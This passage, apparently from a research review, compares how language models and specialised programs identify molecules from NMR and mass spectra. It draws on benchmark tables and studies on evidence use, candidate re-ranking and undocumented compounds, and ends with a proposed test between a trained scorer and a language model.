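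When a reactant was almost identical to the target, differing by a single CH2 for example, the model sometimes copied the reactant instead of making the small change needed to match the spectrum. For some hard molecules, information about the reaction may help more than a better judge would, but small structural differences still need checking.

### Judging from the evidence or from plausibility

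A model can choose the right molecule without using the spectrum, because that molecule looks more likely. *MolP2SBench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this. The model is given a molecule with one piece hidden, two to four candidates for the whole molecule, and some data. The researchers then keep the same candidates but replace the data with data from a different candidate. A model that is using the evidence should change its answer.

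Half the score comes from the original data and half from the substitutions. With three candidates, a model that answers correctly from the original data and follows one of the two substitutions scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

| Score | Proton NMR peaks | Carbon NMR peaks | Infrared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.4% | 44.9% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.2% | 58.1% | 90.7% |
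| Claude Opus 5 | 55.4% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70.6% | 68.7% | 93.1% |

The newest models clearly use the data, but their NMR scores are low for a choice among so few candidates. However, the test makes NMR unusually hard by giving calculated shielding values instead of the familiar shifts in ppm, and only for the visible part of the molecule.

In one puzzle, the models chose between an ether and an ester that differed by a C=O group. The ester's C=O carbon was in the hidden piece, so its signal could not appear in the data. Given the ester's data, Luna and Opus 5 chose the ether, partly because they expected the ester to show a C=O signal. Of the four models in the table, only GPT-6 Astra chose correctly both when given the ester's data and when given the ether's.

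More data sometimes made the judgements worse. Opus 5 chose correctly 55.1% of the time with proton and carbon NMR data together, but 66.2% of the time with the better of the two alone. GPT-6 Astra, however, chose correctly 98.5% of the time when it received every kind of data in the benchmark. All the data were calculated, so the test leaves out the noise and impurities of real spectra.

### Ranking another system's candidates

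*Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs* (Priessner, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used measured spectra as well as simulated ones. The system starts from a guess at the structure, and three specialised programs generate alternatives. Another program predicts each candidate's HSQC spectrum and ranks the candidates by how well the peaks match. HSQC is a two-dimensional NMR spectrum that links each hydrogen to the carbon it is attached to. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then re-ranks the best five candidates.

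The researchers tested 34 molecules, starting either from the true structure or from a wrong isomer:

| Spectra | Starting guess | Right by peak matching | Right after DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | True structure | 29 | 32 |
| Simulated | Wrong isomer | 29 | 29 |
| Simulated, with two false peaks | True structure | 17 | 29 |
| Measured | True structure | 14 | 23 |
| Measured | Wrong isomer | 7 | 8 |

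DeepSeek-R1 helped most when the numerical match was misleading. In one case, false peaks from the solvent gave the right molecule the worst match of the five candidates. The model still ranked it first because other signals fitted its morpholine ring, a ring containing one nitrogen and one oxygen. A scorer that only adds up differences between peaks can't discount solvent signals in this way.

The last row is closest to the situation of a chemist who doesn't know the answer, and there re-ranking added only one molecule. DeepSeek-R1 can't choose a molecule that isn't among the five. The NMR agent built by Espejo Morales and colleagues starts without a guess. With its best language model, it did about as well on what appear to be the same molecules, but with another model it did worse than a general coding agent.

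Even the measured spectra were cleaner than a chemist's would be, because the researchers knew the correct structures when they picked out the peaks. DeepSeek-R1's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its first choice was right, averaging 0.92 for right choices and 0.87 for wrong ones.

### Claude Opus 5 on undocumented compounds

The newer *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 100 compounds. The model received measured data from tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks a molecule into charged fragments and records their masses. Half of the compounds had at least 100 linked records in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The other half had none, so they were unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. The researchers matched the two halves for mass and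 number of peaks.

Without tools, Opus 5 identified 52% of the documented compounds and 2% of the undocumented ones. Specialised models identified up to 32% of the undocumented compounds, so the spectra contained useful information. Opus 5 seems to have relied largely on its memory of well-known molecules.

Tools for checking candidates did not help Opus 5 identify the undocumented compounds. Its success rate stayed at 2% when it was given a program that matched fragments to formulas, and again when a forward simulator was added. Better candidates from a specialised model raised the rate to between 12% and 38%, depending on which specialised model supplied them.

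Once the right molecule was available, Opus 5 was good at recognising it. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper, and cover only compounds for which the specialised model had proposed the right molecule:

| Source of candidates | Compounds | Right molecule proposed | Ranked first by the specialised model | Ranked first by Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRIGID | Documented | 15 | 12 | 14 |
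| MS-GPT | Documented | 29 | 24 | 28 |
| LSM-GEN | Documented | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| FRIGID | Undocumented | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| MS-GPT | Undocumented | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| LSM-GEN | Undocumented | 20 | 16 | 19 |

Opus 5 ranked the candidates better than the specialised models did in every row, though sometimes by a single molecule. It probably didn't rely on memory for the undocumented compounds. The trained model was most useful for proposing molecules, and the language model could do the judging, which reverses the roles in K-MSE.

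However, Opus 5 had help from the forward simulator and the fragment program when it ranked the candidates. The specialised models were built to generate molecules, so a scorer trained to compare candidates with a spectrum might rank them better. Asher and colleagues all work for Matterworks, which makes LSM-GEN, but Opus 5 also improved on the rankings of the two public models.

Mass spectrometry may not be a good guide to NMR either. An NMR shift depends mostly on an atom's immediate surroundings, so a model can learn general rules for it. But molecules often rearrange as they break apart in a mass spectrometer, which makes the fragments harder to predict. This may partly explain why Opus 4.7 did so well on Kamber's NMR problems while Opus 5 did so badly on undocumented compounds.

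Cost could also keep trained scorers in use. Ranking with Opus 5 cost about twenty times as much as running a specialised model alone, and one sample can produce thousands of spectra. Asher and colleagues suggest using the language model only for the few spectra that matter most.

### When the proposing model improves

If better proposers make outside checks unnecessary, a system's checking stage should contribute less as its proposals improve. Xue and colleagues give figures that bear on this. They measured MACROS's first drafts and its refined answers on real spectra, before and after training it further on similar molecules. The numbers are average similarities to the true molecule:

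| Molecules | Draft and refined answer, before further training | Draft and refined answer, after further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural products | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| Published literature | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.74 |
| Metabolites | 0.52 → 0.59 | 0.74 → 0.82 |

The drafts improved greatly, but refinement still helped about as much as before on two of the three sets. It closed a larger share of the remaining gap to a perfect score on all three. For natural products, for example, that share rose from 15% to 22%. The molecules are also fairly large, and the natural products have an average mass of 438.

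This supports the second prediction, with two reservations. Refinement includes both scoring and rewriting, and the further training may have improved both. And because MACROS's drafting model is a specialist, the figures don't show what would happen with a strong general model that can check its own drafts.

### A test that would decide between the predictions

A direct test would have a current language model and a trained scorer rank the same candidates:

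1. Chemists measure the spectra of a few hundred new compounds that no database or paper contains, including some large ones.
2. The language model proposes perhaps 16 molecules for each, and a program adds near-isomers of the true molecule.
3. The same language model ranks the candidates in a fresh conversation, without knowing which are its own.
4. A scorer trained on measured spectra and near-isomers ranks the same candidates from the same data.
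5. The researchers count how often each puts the true molecule first when it is among the candidates.

They should also count how often the language model proposed the true molecule, because Asher and colleagues found that proposing it was the main obstacle. Swapping in another candidate's spectrum, as in *MolP2SBench*, would show whether each judge was using the data.

A few hundred compounds would be enough to detect a moderate difference between the scorer and the language model. If they disagreed about 60 compounds, and the scorer was right on 40 and the language model on 20, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 70 times.

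If the language model ranked the candidates as well as the scorer, even for the large molecules, and combining the two rankings brought no improvement, the scorer would be unnecessary except to save money. If the scorer did clearly better on the large molecules, or caught errors that the language model kept missing, the second prediction would be right for current models. If the language model judged well but seldom proposed the right molecule, chemists would gain more from a specialised model that proposes candidates than from a better scorer.
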